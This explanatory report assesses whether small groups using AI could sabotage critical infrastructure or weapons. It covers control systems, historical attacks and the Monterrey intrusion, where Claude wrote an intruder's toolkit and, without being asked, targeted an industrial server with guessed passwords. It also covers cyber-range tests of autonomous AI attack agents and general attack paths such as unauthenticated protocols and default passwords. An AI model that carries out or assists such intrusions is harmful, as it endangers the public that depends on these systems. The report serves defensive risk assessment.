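# Can a small group using AI hack critical infrastructure or weapon systems, and can formal verification and redundancy prevent it?

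## How can a software attack damage infrastructure or weapons?

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport and hospitals whose failure endangers public safety or the economy. Computers operate machinery in all of these sectors, as well as modern weapons, so someone who takes over the computers may be able to misuse the pumps, circuit breakers or missiles they control. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it much easier to find and exploit flaws in software. In this report, a small group means one person to a few dozen people without the staff, money or intelligence services of a state. Could such a group now use AI to cause large-scale harm in this way, and could better software or better backups prevent it?

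### The control loop

A town's water tank may have a pump that fills it and a sensor that measures the water level. Both are connected to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves or breakers. The PLC reads the level, compares it with limits stored in its memory, and turns the pump on or off as needed. The water then rises or falls, and the PLC repeats the routine with the new level. If the limits are 40% and 80%, the PLC starts the pump below 40%, stops it above 80%, and changes nothing in between.

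Larger installations repeat this arrangement many times. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes loops of sensors, controllers and actuators (the devices that move something) that repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes. One loop can set the target value, or set point, for another. Operators watch the process on a screen and adjust the set points. Where the equipment is spread over a region, a control centre collects the readings and sends commands by radio, telephone line or fibre.

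A control loop follows its commands even when they are wrong. NIST's list of accidental causes of trouble includes an operator typing 100 instead of 10 as a set point. An attacker who can change values in the PLC could make the same change deliberately. In the water tank, raising the upper limit would make the water overflow, and a false sensor reading could do the same. False data on the operator's screen would hide the problem for a while.

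Engineers already had to plan for failures like these, because sensors break and people mistype. Many hazardous plants therefore have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and logic, that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. For the tank, this might be a float switch that cuts power to the pump when the level reaches 95%, whatever the PLC commands. Designers traditionally kept safety systems physically separate from the ordinary controls. Some newer products let the two communicate or combine them in one device, which is convenient but reduces that separation.

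### Office IT and operational technology

The PLC, the operator's screen and the network between them are operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. The utility's e-mail and billing run on office information technology (IT). The two increasingly use the same kinds of hardware and software, but in an office the main concern is to keep data private and correct, and restarting a computer is a normal way to fix it. In OT, human safety comes first and the running of the process second, and even a momentary stop may be unacceptable.

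The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies note in *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) that damage from an IT incident is often limited to lost data or an unavailable service, whereas OT directly controls physical processes. Isolation and unusual, proprietary equipment used to give OT some protection. Companies have since linked it to their office networks and to remote maintenance services, and have adopted standard operating systems. These changes save money and trips to distant sites, but they may also let an intruder in the office network reach the controls.

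### Why the flaws stay open

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability, but only on machines where it is installed. A zero-day is a vulnerability the supplier does not know about, so no patch exists.

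Old flaws can be just as useful to an attacker as zero-days. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, observed in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that a supplier who announces a patch also helps attackers target machines that lack it. Its example is the credit-reporting company Equifax, which by mid-May 2017 had not installed a patch that was available in March. Attackers used the flaw to expose the personal data of more than 145 million people.

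Equifax was running office IT, where patching is comparatively easy and often automatic. In operational technology (OT), both the supplier and the owner need to test a change thoroughly, and the owner may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Some systems must then be revalidated before returning to service, and others run on operating systems that no longer receive patches. NIST puts the usual life of OT equipment at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office IT. Old controllers may lack the memory or computing power for modern protections such as encryption. CISA also warns that checking for flaws with an ordinary network scan can knock an old device offline.

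A deeper problem is that many OT protocols, the rules by which devices exchange messages, have "no authentication at any level", according to NIST. The receiving device does not check who sent a command. If the tank's PLC uses such a protocol, a correctly formed command from an intruder's laptop will stop the pump just as one from the control room would. Because this weakness is in the protocol's design, there may be no programming mistake for a patch to correct.

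CISA wrote in February 2026 guidance, quoted by the trade outlet MeriTalk, that secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades. Owners have been slow to adopt them because of cost, complexity and the risk of disrupting operations, according to WaterISAC (2026), a security information service for water utilities. Using AI to find flaws before attackers do therefore adds little where the weakness is already well known and the owner cannot easily replace the equipment.

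### From entry to physical effect

An intruder who breaks into a utility's network must still learn how the industrial process works before they can cause a predictable effect, such as flooding a town. For this reason, *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides an attack on industrial controls into two stages. This section divides it a little more finely.

- **Entry.** The attacker gets into some computer that belongs to the utility, perhaps one that handles bills. They may be able to steal or lock data, but the pump runs as before.
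- **Reaching the controls.** The attacker gets from that computer to the OT network and can exchange messages with the PLC.
- **Understanding the process.** The attacker works out which of the many values in the PLC governs the pump, what the limits mean, and what else would react to a change.
- **Lasting physical effect.** The attacker keeps the process in a harmful state although the control logic, the safety system and the staff all tend to push it back.

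*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) gives some idea of how often attacks fail before they cause damage. The experiment connected real commercial controllers to simulated physical processes, including a tank with an on-off pump, and had AI agents attack the controllers. (An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human guidance.) The agents started with network access to the controller, so the experiment covered only the part of the path after entry.

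| Point reached | Runs, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Obtained valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed a value that the process used | 137 |
| Held the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Of the 137 runs that changed a relevant value, 62 never produced the lasting effect because the controllers were still regulating the process. In a heating task, for example, automatic cooling started only five degrees above the temperature that the agent had to exceed, so an agent that heated too far triggered cooling that reversed its progress. In a separate comparison, Zhou and colleagues gave some agents a fuller view of what was happening inside the process, and 64.0% of them turned a relevant change into a lasting effect, compared with 44.2% of the others.

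It is unclear how far these results carry over to a real plant. The simulated processes were simple and thirty seconds is a short time, while a real site has more equipment and a crew who may notice that something is wrong. On the other hand, each agent had at most an hour and 100 actions, and a patient intruder could take months. Nearly a third of the runs succeeded completely, which is not very reassuring. The experiment does show that an attacker can gain access to a controller without being able to control the process, so a count of break-ins will overstate the number of attackers who can do physical damage.

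The gap also gives defenders more places to stop an attack. According to the think tank New America's introduction to their paper, Assante and Lee believe that industrial networks are more defensible than office IT. This claim is about well-designed networks, and it is compatible with the weaknesses listed above because many existing networks are not well designed. In *Consider the consequences*, a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, Wyman argues that some of the protection should be physical because the worst effects of an attack are physical. For example, an overflow pipe on the water tank works no matter who controls the PLC.

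An overflowing tank is a local nuisance. To harm a large population, an attacker would have to repeat the effect at many sites or attack a system whose failure would spread to others, most obviously the power grid. NIST describes how losing a communications link could take a large generator offline, unbalance the grid and cause a wide blackout, which could then affect water treatment, refineries and pipelines.

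### Weapons and air gaps

Modern weapons rely on networked computers. GAO found that computers enable nearly all the functions of US weapon systems, from keeping a pilot's oxygen supply stable to intercepting an incoming missile. The US broadcaster WRAL noted in its coverage of GAO's findings that older weapons, some from before the Vietnam War, were naturally hard to hack because they hardly depended on computers or networks. Newer weapons exchange data with military networks and sometimes with contractors' networks, and they rely on outside systems for navigation and orders. Each of these connections serves a military purpose but also gives attackers a possible way in.

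An attacker who breaks into one part of a machine can use its internal connections to control other parts. In 2015 researchers remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee, including its engine and brakes. They entered through an internet-connected component that had nothing to do with braking but shared an internal network with the parts that drive the car.

The usual defense is an air gap, which means keeping a system physically disconnected from the internet and other networks. This removes the easiest route and forces an attacker to get close, recruit an insider or tamper with something that will later be carried inside. Other routes remain because people still have to move data in and out, and GAO mentions USB devices and compact discs as possible carriers of an attack. GAO also found that some weapons that don't connect directly to a network do connect to other equipment, such as electrical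 systems, that may be on the public internet.

Patching is no easier for the armed forces than for a water utility. One weapons programme in GAO's report needed months to test and install patches that were due within three weeks, according to *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (The Intercept, 2018).

### Capability, intent and opportunity

To deliberately cause harm through any of these systems, an attacker needs capability, intent and opportunity. They must be able to turn access into a lasting physical effect, and they must want to cause harm, which most people with the skills do not. They must also be able to reach a system with a weakness they can use.

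CISA (2025) and partner agencies warned that attackers who compromise operational technology (OT) tend to target a particular product rather than a particular organisation, because the same weakness exists wherever the product is used. Even a small town's waterworks can become a target because of the controller it bought.

AI most directly affects an attacker's capability. The US Defense Department sorts attackers into four tiers, which GAO reproduces. The lowest has little or no organised capability and relies on public information. The highest can run long, complex operations and may build up detailed knowledge of the target. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI and infrastructure security, includes lower barriers to expertise and faster attacks among the ways AI changes the risk. Uplift is how much more an actor can do with AI than without it. The main question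 is whether uplift can move a small group from near the bottom of the Defense Department's scale to near the top.

Defenders can also use AI to audit software and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Two older approaches are meant to make the system itself harder to break.

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or design meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. For the water tank, a proof might show that the PLC never runs the pump when the measured level is above 80%, but not that the measurement is accurate.

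Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function, such as a second pump, so that the function continues if one fails. It works well against chance breakdowns, but NIST cautions that it may not be enough against a malicious attack. Two identical pumps controlled by the same PLC are vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several supposedly separate components at once.

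## What have attackers done to infrastructure, without AI and with it?

Intruders have broken into many utilities, but they made the equipment do what they wanted in only a few publicly known cases. The table lists five of the best documented of these cases. As far as investigators have reported, AI played no important part in any of them. The Polish entry draws on the *Energy Sector Incident Report* and the *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), both by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team.

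| Attack | Attacker | Physical effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy Shire, Australia, 2000 | One former contractor | About 800,000 litres of sewage spilled | Repeated faults over about three months |
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | Probably the US and Israel | About 1,000 centrifuges lost | Months |
| Western Ukraine and Kyiv region, December 2015 | Russian military intelligence | About 225,000 customers without power | Up to six hours |
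| Kyiv, December 2016 | Russian military intelligence | About a fifth of the city's power lost | A little over an hour |
| Poland, December 2025 | A group linked to Russia's FSB security service | A turbine stopped at one heat and power plant | A short outage, with no loss of heating |

### One insider

Vitek Boden worked for the contractor that installed radio-controlled equipment at the sewage pumping stations of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland. After he left the firm, the local council turned him down for a job. Between February and April 2000 he sent false radio commands to the pumping stations at least 46 times, and sewage ran into creeks, parks and the grounds of a hotel. Council staff at first blamed faults in the new system. The attacks stopped when police pulled Boden over and found a laptop and radio equipment in his car. A court sentenced him to two years in prison.

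Boden could work alone and without a zero-day because the equipment obeyed any correctly formed message. He also had about two years' experience with the system, which he had helped install. An outsider would have had to work out what each command did.

### States with time to prepare

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked the controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no connection to the internet. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Analysts still disagree about how long the attack delayed Iran's nuclear programme. Journalists and former officials have attributed Stuxnet to the US and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged responsibility.

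The security company Symantec, which analysed the software, estimated that five to ten core developers had worked on it for about six months, besides testers and managers. The core team was small, but it knew in advance which controllers Natanz used and how the plant had arranged them, and it had four zero-days to use on one target. The New York Times reported that Israel had tested the software on centrifuges of the same type. Intelligence about a secret plant and a copy of its machines to practise on are much harder to get than ten good programmers.

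The attackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 relied more on patience than on secret intelligence. They hacked three regional electricity companies through e-mail attachments, then spent at least six months learning how the companies ran their networks. On 23 December they took over operators' workstations and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They also disabled the devices that relayed commands to the substations, so the companies could not switch the power back on from the control room.

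Crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand, which restored power to everyone within about six hours. The control centres took more than two months to recover fully. Nobody has published a count of the attackers, but several people were probably working at once. The three companies lost power within about half an hour of one another, and operators at one of them watched somebody else move the pointer on their screens.

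A year later the same attackers cut off a large substation outside Kyiv. This time they used malware to send commands to the breakers, which took more skill to prepare but fewer people to carry out. Staff again restored power by hand. The security analyst Joe Slowik later argued that the attackers had wanted to do more lasting damage by also disabling protective relays, so that a hurried reconnection might wreck grid equipment. He thinks they failed because of an error in their own code, which would partly explain why the blackout was short.

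In 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included both blackouts. This is again a small group, but its members had government salaries, other colleagues and no reason to fear arrest in Russia.

Criminals without state backing have mostly stayed in office IT, but their attacks can still disrupt infrastructure. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline interrupted fuel deliveries along the US East Coast because the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution.

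### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather in Poland, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska compared the attacks to arson because the hackers' only aim that day was destruction.

The attackers got into the wind and solar farms through internet-facing remote-access devices that did not require multi-factor authentication. Much of the equipment behind those devices still had its default passwords. The attackers ruined the controllers that connect each farm's substation to the grid company, so the company could no longer monitor or control the farms, but they kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thought the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but calculated that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised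 the Polish grid at the time.

The attackers in Poland cut communications while the power was still flowing, whereas those in Ukraine in 2015 opened the breakers first and then cut communications to delay the repair. CERT Polska does not explain why. The attackers in Poland may have lacked the knowledge to do more, or they may have been in a hurry, since part of the destruction appears to have run automatically, going through a site's devices in order and stopping in a network segment as soon as it failed on one. Simple precautions also helped. Where a site had set its own password on the operators' computer, the attackers could not guess it and the computer survived.

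Intruders had explored the large heat and power plant's network between March and July 2025, focusing on the industrial systems, and had copied its database of user credentials. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people came back in December, but the pattern suggested they had. The December attackers tried to spread a wiper, malware that destroys data, to machines across the network, but the plant's detection software recognised and blocked it.

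More than seven months later, in August 2026, CERT Polska disclosed a parallel attack on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. There the attackers did shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system, which interrupted the combined production of heat and electricity. The operators reacted quickly and customers kept their heating. A misconfiguration had let the attackers reach the controls through a private mobile-data network, a route that CERT Polska believes nobody had used in a real attack before. Surveys suggested that the same misconfiguration was common in Poland.

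CERT Polska concluded that a single actor carried out the attacks covered in its first report, but it did not estimate how many people took part. The actor had spent months preparing and brought sabotaged controller software. This software matched no version in use at the affected farms, so it probably came from somewhere else. According to Paganini (2026), in *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*, CERT Polska attributed the campaign to Static Tundra, a group linked to the FSB.

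### An AI-assisted intruder in Monterrey

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored operators had used AI against roughly 30 organisations. The AI handled 80 to 90% of the operational tasks, according to *No Longer Invisible*, Government Technology's round-up of infrastructure attacks.

The most detailed case involving a utility comes from Mexico. In late February 2026 the company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of files from an intruder who had broken into several Mexican government organisations since December. One victim was the water and drainage utility of the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit asked for help from Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial networks, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes what the two companies found.

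Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the operation and to write and improve the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and write it up in Spanish. In January, once inside the utility's office network, the intruder asked Claude to survey it. Claude identified a server that passed data between the office and the industrial equipment as a valuable target, although nobody had told it to look for such a server. It then generated a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder had entered the industrial network.

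The files document AI's part in the intrusion unusually well. Claude wrote the intruder's main toolkit, a 17,000-line program, and revised it when parts failed. Claude also identified the industrial server within hours of the intruder's entry. Dragos estimates that building such tools would once have taken days or weeks. Nobody ran the same intrusion without AI, so the estimate rests on the company's experience, but it is plausible.

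It is harder to know what the intruder could have done without AI. Dragos observed that this person "did not demonstrate meaningful knowledge of OT or ICS" (ICS stands for industrial control systems). But someone who has AI do the survey has little occasion to show such knowledge, so the intruder may still have had some. Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026) goes further and asserts that the attackers could not have found their way towards the industrial side without AI. This seems too strong, because intruders at the large Polish plant had gone looking for industrial systems, and most of the machines whose files they opened had names that revealed their purpose. The article's title also overstates what happened in Mexico by calling it a "strike", since the login failed.

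Dragos argues that prevention alone will protect industrial networks less and less well, and that owners also need monitoring and detection, which it has a commercial interest in saying because it sells both. In Monterrey, though, the defense that worked was apparently an ordinary password. Some of what Dragos wrote deserves more weight because it goes against that interest. Dragos found that current AI models offered attackers no new industrial capabilities, and it complained that public discussion had amplified fear and hype about AI agents disrupting infrastructure.

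A second case from February 2026 suggests that attackers may now need little skill to break in. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The attacker reportedly used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to take over several devices, which had weak passwords and no second login step. GAO relied on industry reporting and mentions no effect on physical equipment, so the case is evidence only about break-ins.

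GAO's other example, from June 2026, may matter more for well-defended sites. An attacker used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and look for ways to avoid detection. Detection software saved the large Polish heat and power plant. If attackers can cheaply and repeatedly test their code against such software, it will stop fewer of them.

### Water and power in the summer of 2026

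Attackers linked to Iran had been active in the US since the spring. On 7 April federal agencies warned that one such group was exploiting PLCs in local government, water and energy to cause disruption. Government Technology lists several other incidents from those months. Los Angeles's transit authority had to check hundreds of servers after a breach in March, though trains and buses kept running. US officials also suspected Iranian groups of getting into the gauges on fuel tanks at petrol stations, where the intruders did no damage.

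A group calling itself Ababil of Minab claimed the Los Angeles attack and described itself as pro-Iranian activists, while other reports tied the attack to the Iranian state. Such conflicting accounts make it hard to judge what small groups can do, because a state can use a volunteer group's name as cover and volunteers can exaggerate their part in an attack.

By early August, dozens of water utilities across at least 12 states had reported intrusions that allegedly involved Iranian attackers targeting PLCs, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the intruders changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. (A drop in pressure can let contaminated water seep into the pipes.) Sabin also cites a report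 in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a UK power plant, which then shut down for four days. The shutdown did not affect the country's wider power supply. In late August it was still unclear what type of plant it was and which devices the hackers had accessed.

The main official evidence that attackers have used AI against infrastructure is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory issued on 19 August by the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA. The agencies wrote that attackers were using AI to generate scripts that were disguised as legitimate monitoring tools and could read and change the contents of Siemens controllers. The attackers looked for controllers that anyone could reach over the internet and that had outdated software or default login settings. The agencies judged that the activity was probably reconnaissance and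 preparation for later disruption. They named no attacker and reported no physical effects.

The advisory documents that attackers aimed AI-written code at controllers in several US industries. It does not establish that AI caused the pressure changes in the water systems. Sabin links the two by noting that the same type of device played a key role in the water attacks. That makes a common attacker plausible, but it does not prove that AI contributed to any particular incident. The agencies also wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools. They gave no measurement of this and did not explain how they recognised that AI had written the scripts.

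Most of the experts who filled these gaps in the press work for companies with something to sell. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had "medium confidence" that the same attackers were behind the American and British incidents. Nozomi makes one of the monitoring products that the agencies name as examples in their advisory. Mueller also said that attackers used to need their own controller to study, or long hours with technical manuals, and that AI can shorten that work.

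Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial systems, told Greig that reconnaissance was the first half of an attack and that the second half took little effort once the first was done. Zhou and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because their AI agents often changed a relevant value in a controller without producing a lasting effect. But changing a town's water pressure for long enough to trigger a boil-water notice evidently does not require the skill that went into Stuxnet.

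### Warnings from Switzerland and Italy

On 24 November 2026 Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the country's first attacks with AI agents on companies and operators of critical infrastructure, in at least two sectors. According to the NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, the attackers used publicly available agents that search for weaknesses, choose tools, evaluate results and plan the next step. Security professionals use the same software to test their clients' defences. The agents got in by exploiting standard or easily guessed passwords and known vulnerabilities, and could switch methods when a defence blocked one.

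The agency initially wrote that every such attack it knew of had compromised the victim's IT systems. But two days later its director, Florian Schütz, told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that four of the five confirmed attacks had successfully broken in, according to *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026). Three of the five targeted infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded. There were no major outages, and nobody yet knew who was responsible.

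Four successes out of five is weak evidence of how often such attacks work. Victims are more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt, and an AI agent that tries a few passwords and stops looks much like the automated probing that every internet-facing computer receives. The agency also found that the number of AI attack agents accessible over the internet had almost doubled since October. That figure doesn't show how often attacks work either, because it measures how widely people are running the tools, some of them presumably for legitimate testing.

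The same week, Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) warned that it had detected several attacks with AI agents on Italian targets and that criminals with less expertise could use the tools, according to Punto Informatico's *Cyberattacchi con agenti AI*. The article reports that such attacks take a few hours and run without human intervention. It adds that attackers had used one of the same tools against the European Commission and several US government agencies, including the CIA, so the victims are not all small organisations with neglected computers.

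Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026) reports the ACN's assessment that AI agents let even loosely organised attackers work with an effectiveness and on a scale that used to require skilled people and money. The ACN has no product to sell, but government agencies also have reasons to sound urgent, and its director was using the occasion to press executives to replace outdated systems. Neither the Swiss nor the Italian agency reported that an AI agent had changed a physical process.

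### Easy entry, limited damage

Nearly all recent cases in which investigators have described how attackers got in involved default or weak passwords, or equipment that anyone could reach over the internet. In May 2026, Poland's internal security agency issued a warning about attacks on infrastructure. A report on that warning, quoted in Government Technology, makes the same observation and adds that small utilities are attractive targets because their defences tend to be immature. AI has mostly let attackers try the old ways in faster and at more places, rather than giving them new ones. It also lets people try who could not have written the tools themselves. An owner who changes the passwords and takes the controllers off the internet removes much of that advantage, at least for now.

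The damage has stayed limited partly because attackers who concentrate on easy targets will tend to hit small ones, and partly because infrastructure has spare capacity. The reported shutdown in Britain lasted far longer than either Ukrainian blackout, but the public barely noticed because the rest of the grid made up for the missing plant. No attack in which investigators have documented a role for AI has disrupted power for as many people as the 2015 attack in Ukraine.

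Boden caused his spill alone, with an insider's knowledge. Investigators or officials linked most of the other physical effects described here to a state. The evidence of AI use is firmest in Monterrey and Switzerland, where the attackers are unknown and could well have been small groups, but no one has reported that they disrupted a physical process. So there is not yet a documented case of a small group of outsiders using AI to do serious physical damage. But the most capable agents have been available for only a few months, about as long as the attackers in Ukraine spent preparing.

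The record is also incomplete. Sky TG24 mentions tampering with refrigerated supply chains in France, Italy and other European countries as a recent attack with serious consequences, but it gives no figures for the damage and does not attribute the attack to AI agents. The stopped turbine, the most serious physical effect of the Polish attacks, was not made public for more than seven months. If investigators take that long again, the full effects of the autumn 2026 attacks will not be known until mid-2027.

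## How well do AI systems attack protected and industrial networks in tests?

Investigators of a real attack can rarely tell how much AI helped the attacker. In a test, researchers can give several AI models the same target, run each model many times and record where it fails. Most of these tests use a cyber range, a simulated network built to test attack or defence. But a cyber range is simpler than a real company's network and usually has nobody trying to stop the attack.

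The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built several ranges of increasing difficulty. The table shows how often AI agents completed a whole attack on three of these ranges without human help. All the models in the table are closed, meaning people can use them only through a service the developer controls.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
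| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
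| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

### Weakly defended networks

The Last Ones simulates a small company with weak defences. The agent starts with access to the network and needs 32 steps to take it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model.

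In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that focuses on operational technology (OT). It got stuck in the parts that simulate ordinary IT, so the failure shows little about its skill with industrial controls. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had not released a new model in between, so product launches may not reflect all of the progress.

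Both ranges were easy targets in that nobody was defending them and agents were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. But AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the model was still making progress when it reached the limit, so an attacker with more money could have let it continue.

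AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can handle, measured by the time a human expert would need. With a tight limit on tokens, AISI expected Claude Sonnet 4.5 to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could handle had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

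Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI ran out of tasks long enough to measure them. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that should take an expert eight hours or more. The doubling time is a rough figure because there were only six of these tasks and AISI had timed few people on them. But the research non-profit METR found a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, for software engineering in general.

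### Zero Energy

The Zero Energy range simulates the office network of a made-up company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a route for the attacker in earlier ranges, but it left none in this one and followed many standard defensive practices. A successful attacker would therefore have to find a weakness the designers had overlooked.

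On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had broken in on every run except one, which an unrelated fault cut short. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded, although AISI thinks it might have with more time or different instructions. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. A small group could easily afford either amount.

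Many headlines instead used the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) also reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Some journalists wrote that AI had done in five hours what took people five months, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the people were building the network, not breaking into it. The comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed.

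The models' methods may matter more than their speed. Given only a goal, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. In the real infrastructure attacks that investigators have described, AI has mostly helped people try familiar methods faster. Zero Energy suggests that AI will not always be limited to this role.

The result has several limitations. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions, so someone who simply signs up for GPT-6.2 Astra should not expect the same help. OpenAI also vets people who want broader access for security work. The simulated machines had automatic protection software, but AISI turned off one of Windows' built-in defences because it did not work properly in the simulation. The machines also lacked patches issued since September.

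The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that companies accumulate. This probably made it easier to navigate, but it also removed some of the usual ways in, such as careless employees and neglected servers.

AISI also made a set-up mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords, but in effect they started inside the network. This is not a serious objection, because breaking in is not usually the hardest part of an attack on infrastructure. Intruders have often got into utilities with a default password or through equipment exposed to the internet. In the next version, AISI plans to test agents from outside and inside the network separately.

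A more important limitation seems to be that no security team was watching, so the test did not measure whether the models would have escaped notice. A competent team might well notice something in 15 hours, although a small water utility may have nobody on duty overnight.

Another reason for caution comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but Irregular did not see it succeed against fully hardened ones. Its success rate at evading detection was 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet the same model broke into Zero Energy in every completed run. The foothold may explain part of the difference, and the two organisations may also mean different things by "hardened".

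AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model qualifies if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability, but it does not establish that the models could break into many real critical systems.

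The test also does not measure uplift directly, because AISI did not compare human attackers who had the model with similar people who did not. Still, an agent that needs no human help would be useful to someone with few skills if they could get a version without safeguards.

### Adding a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could attack a network while another AI agent defended it. In a simulated military intelligence operation, the attackers took over all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. The defender was less effective on a simulated company network, where it slowed the attackers to about a third of their previous speed and reduced the number of machines they took over by 45%.

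A smaller AI model noticed the intruders ten times as fast but defended the company network less well. It failed to replace passwords and locked itself out, and the attackers took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

Several of the researchers work for a company that develops security AI, including the smaller model in the test, and others work for one that sells cyber ranges. Their paper was published in April 2026, before the models that solved Zero Energy. The owner of a power plant may also not be able to use such a defender in the same way. In one arrangement, the defender had full control of every machine and could change settings across the network within minutes. In OT, an untested change might itself stop the process.

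### From access to physical effect

Zero Energy is an office network with no pumps or breakers. An agent that took over a similar network at a water company would still have to reach the controllers and work out what they do. The PLCBench experiment by Zhou and colleagues tested the later part of such an attack. Agents based on five AI models each attacked every combination of four controllers and four simulated processes three times, and 75 of the 240 runs had a lasting physical effect.

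Most failures came early. In 98 runs the agent never obtained valid data from the controller, and 96 of these runs involved the same two controllers. Each controller had its own way of communicating, and the agents often could not work out how to communicate with those two. In a separate comparison, the agents attacked a simulated controller that used one standard protocol for everything. In all 60 runs the agent changed a value that the process used, and half the runs ended in a lasting effect.

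Zhou and colleagues think unusual equipment mostly delays attacks, and that better models will need less and less time to get past it. Two of the five models already obtained data from both difficult controllers in some runs. Once an agent could read valid data, it nearly always managed to change something relevant as well, and only five runs failed between those two steps. The researchers had deliberately left the controllers open to such changes, as many real ones are.

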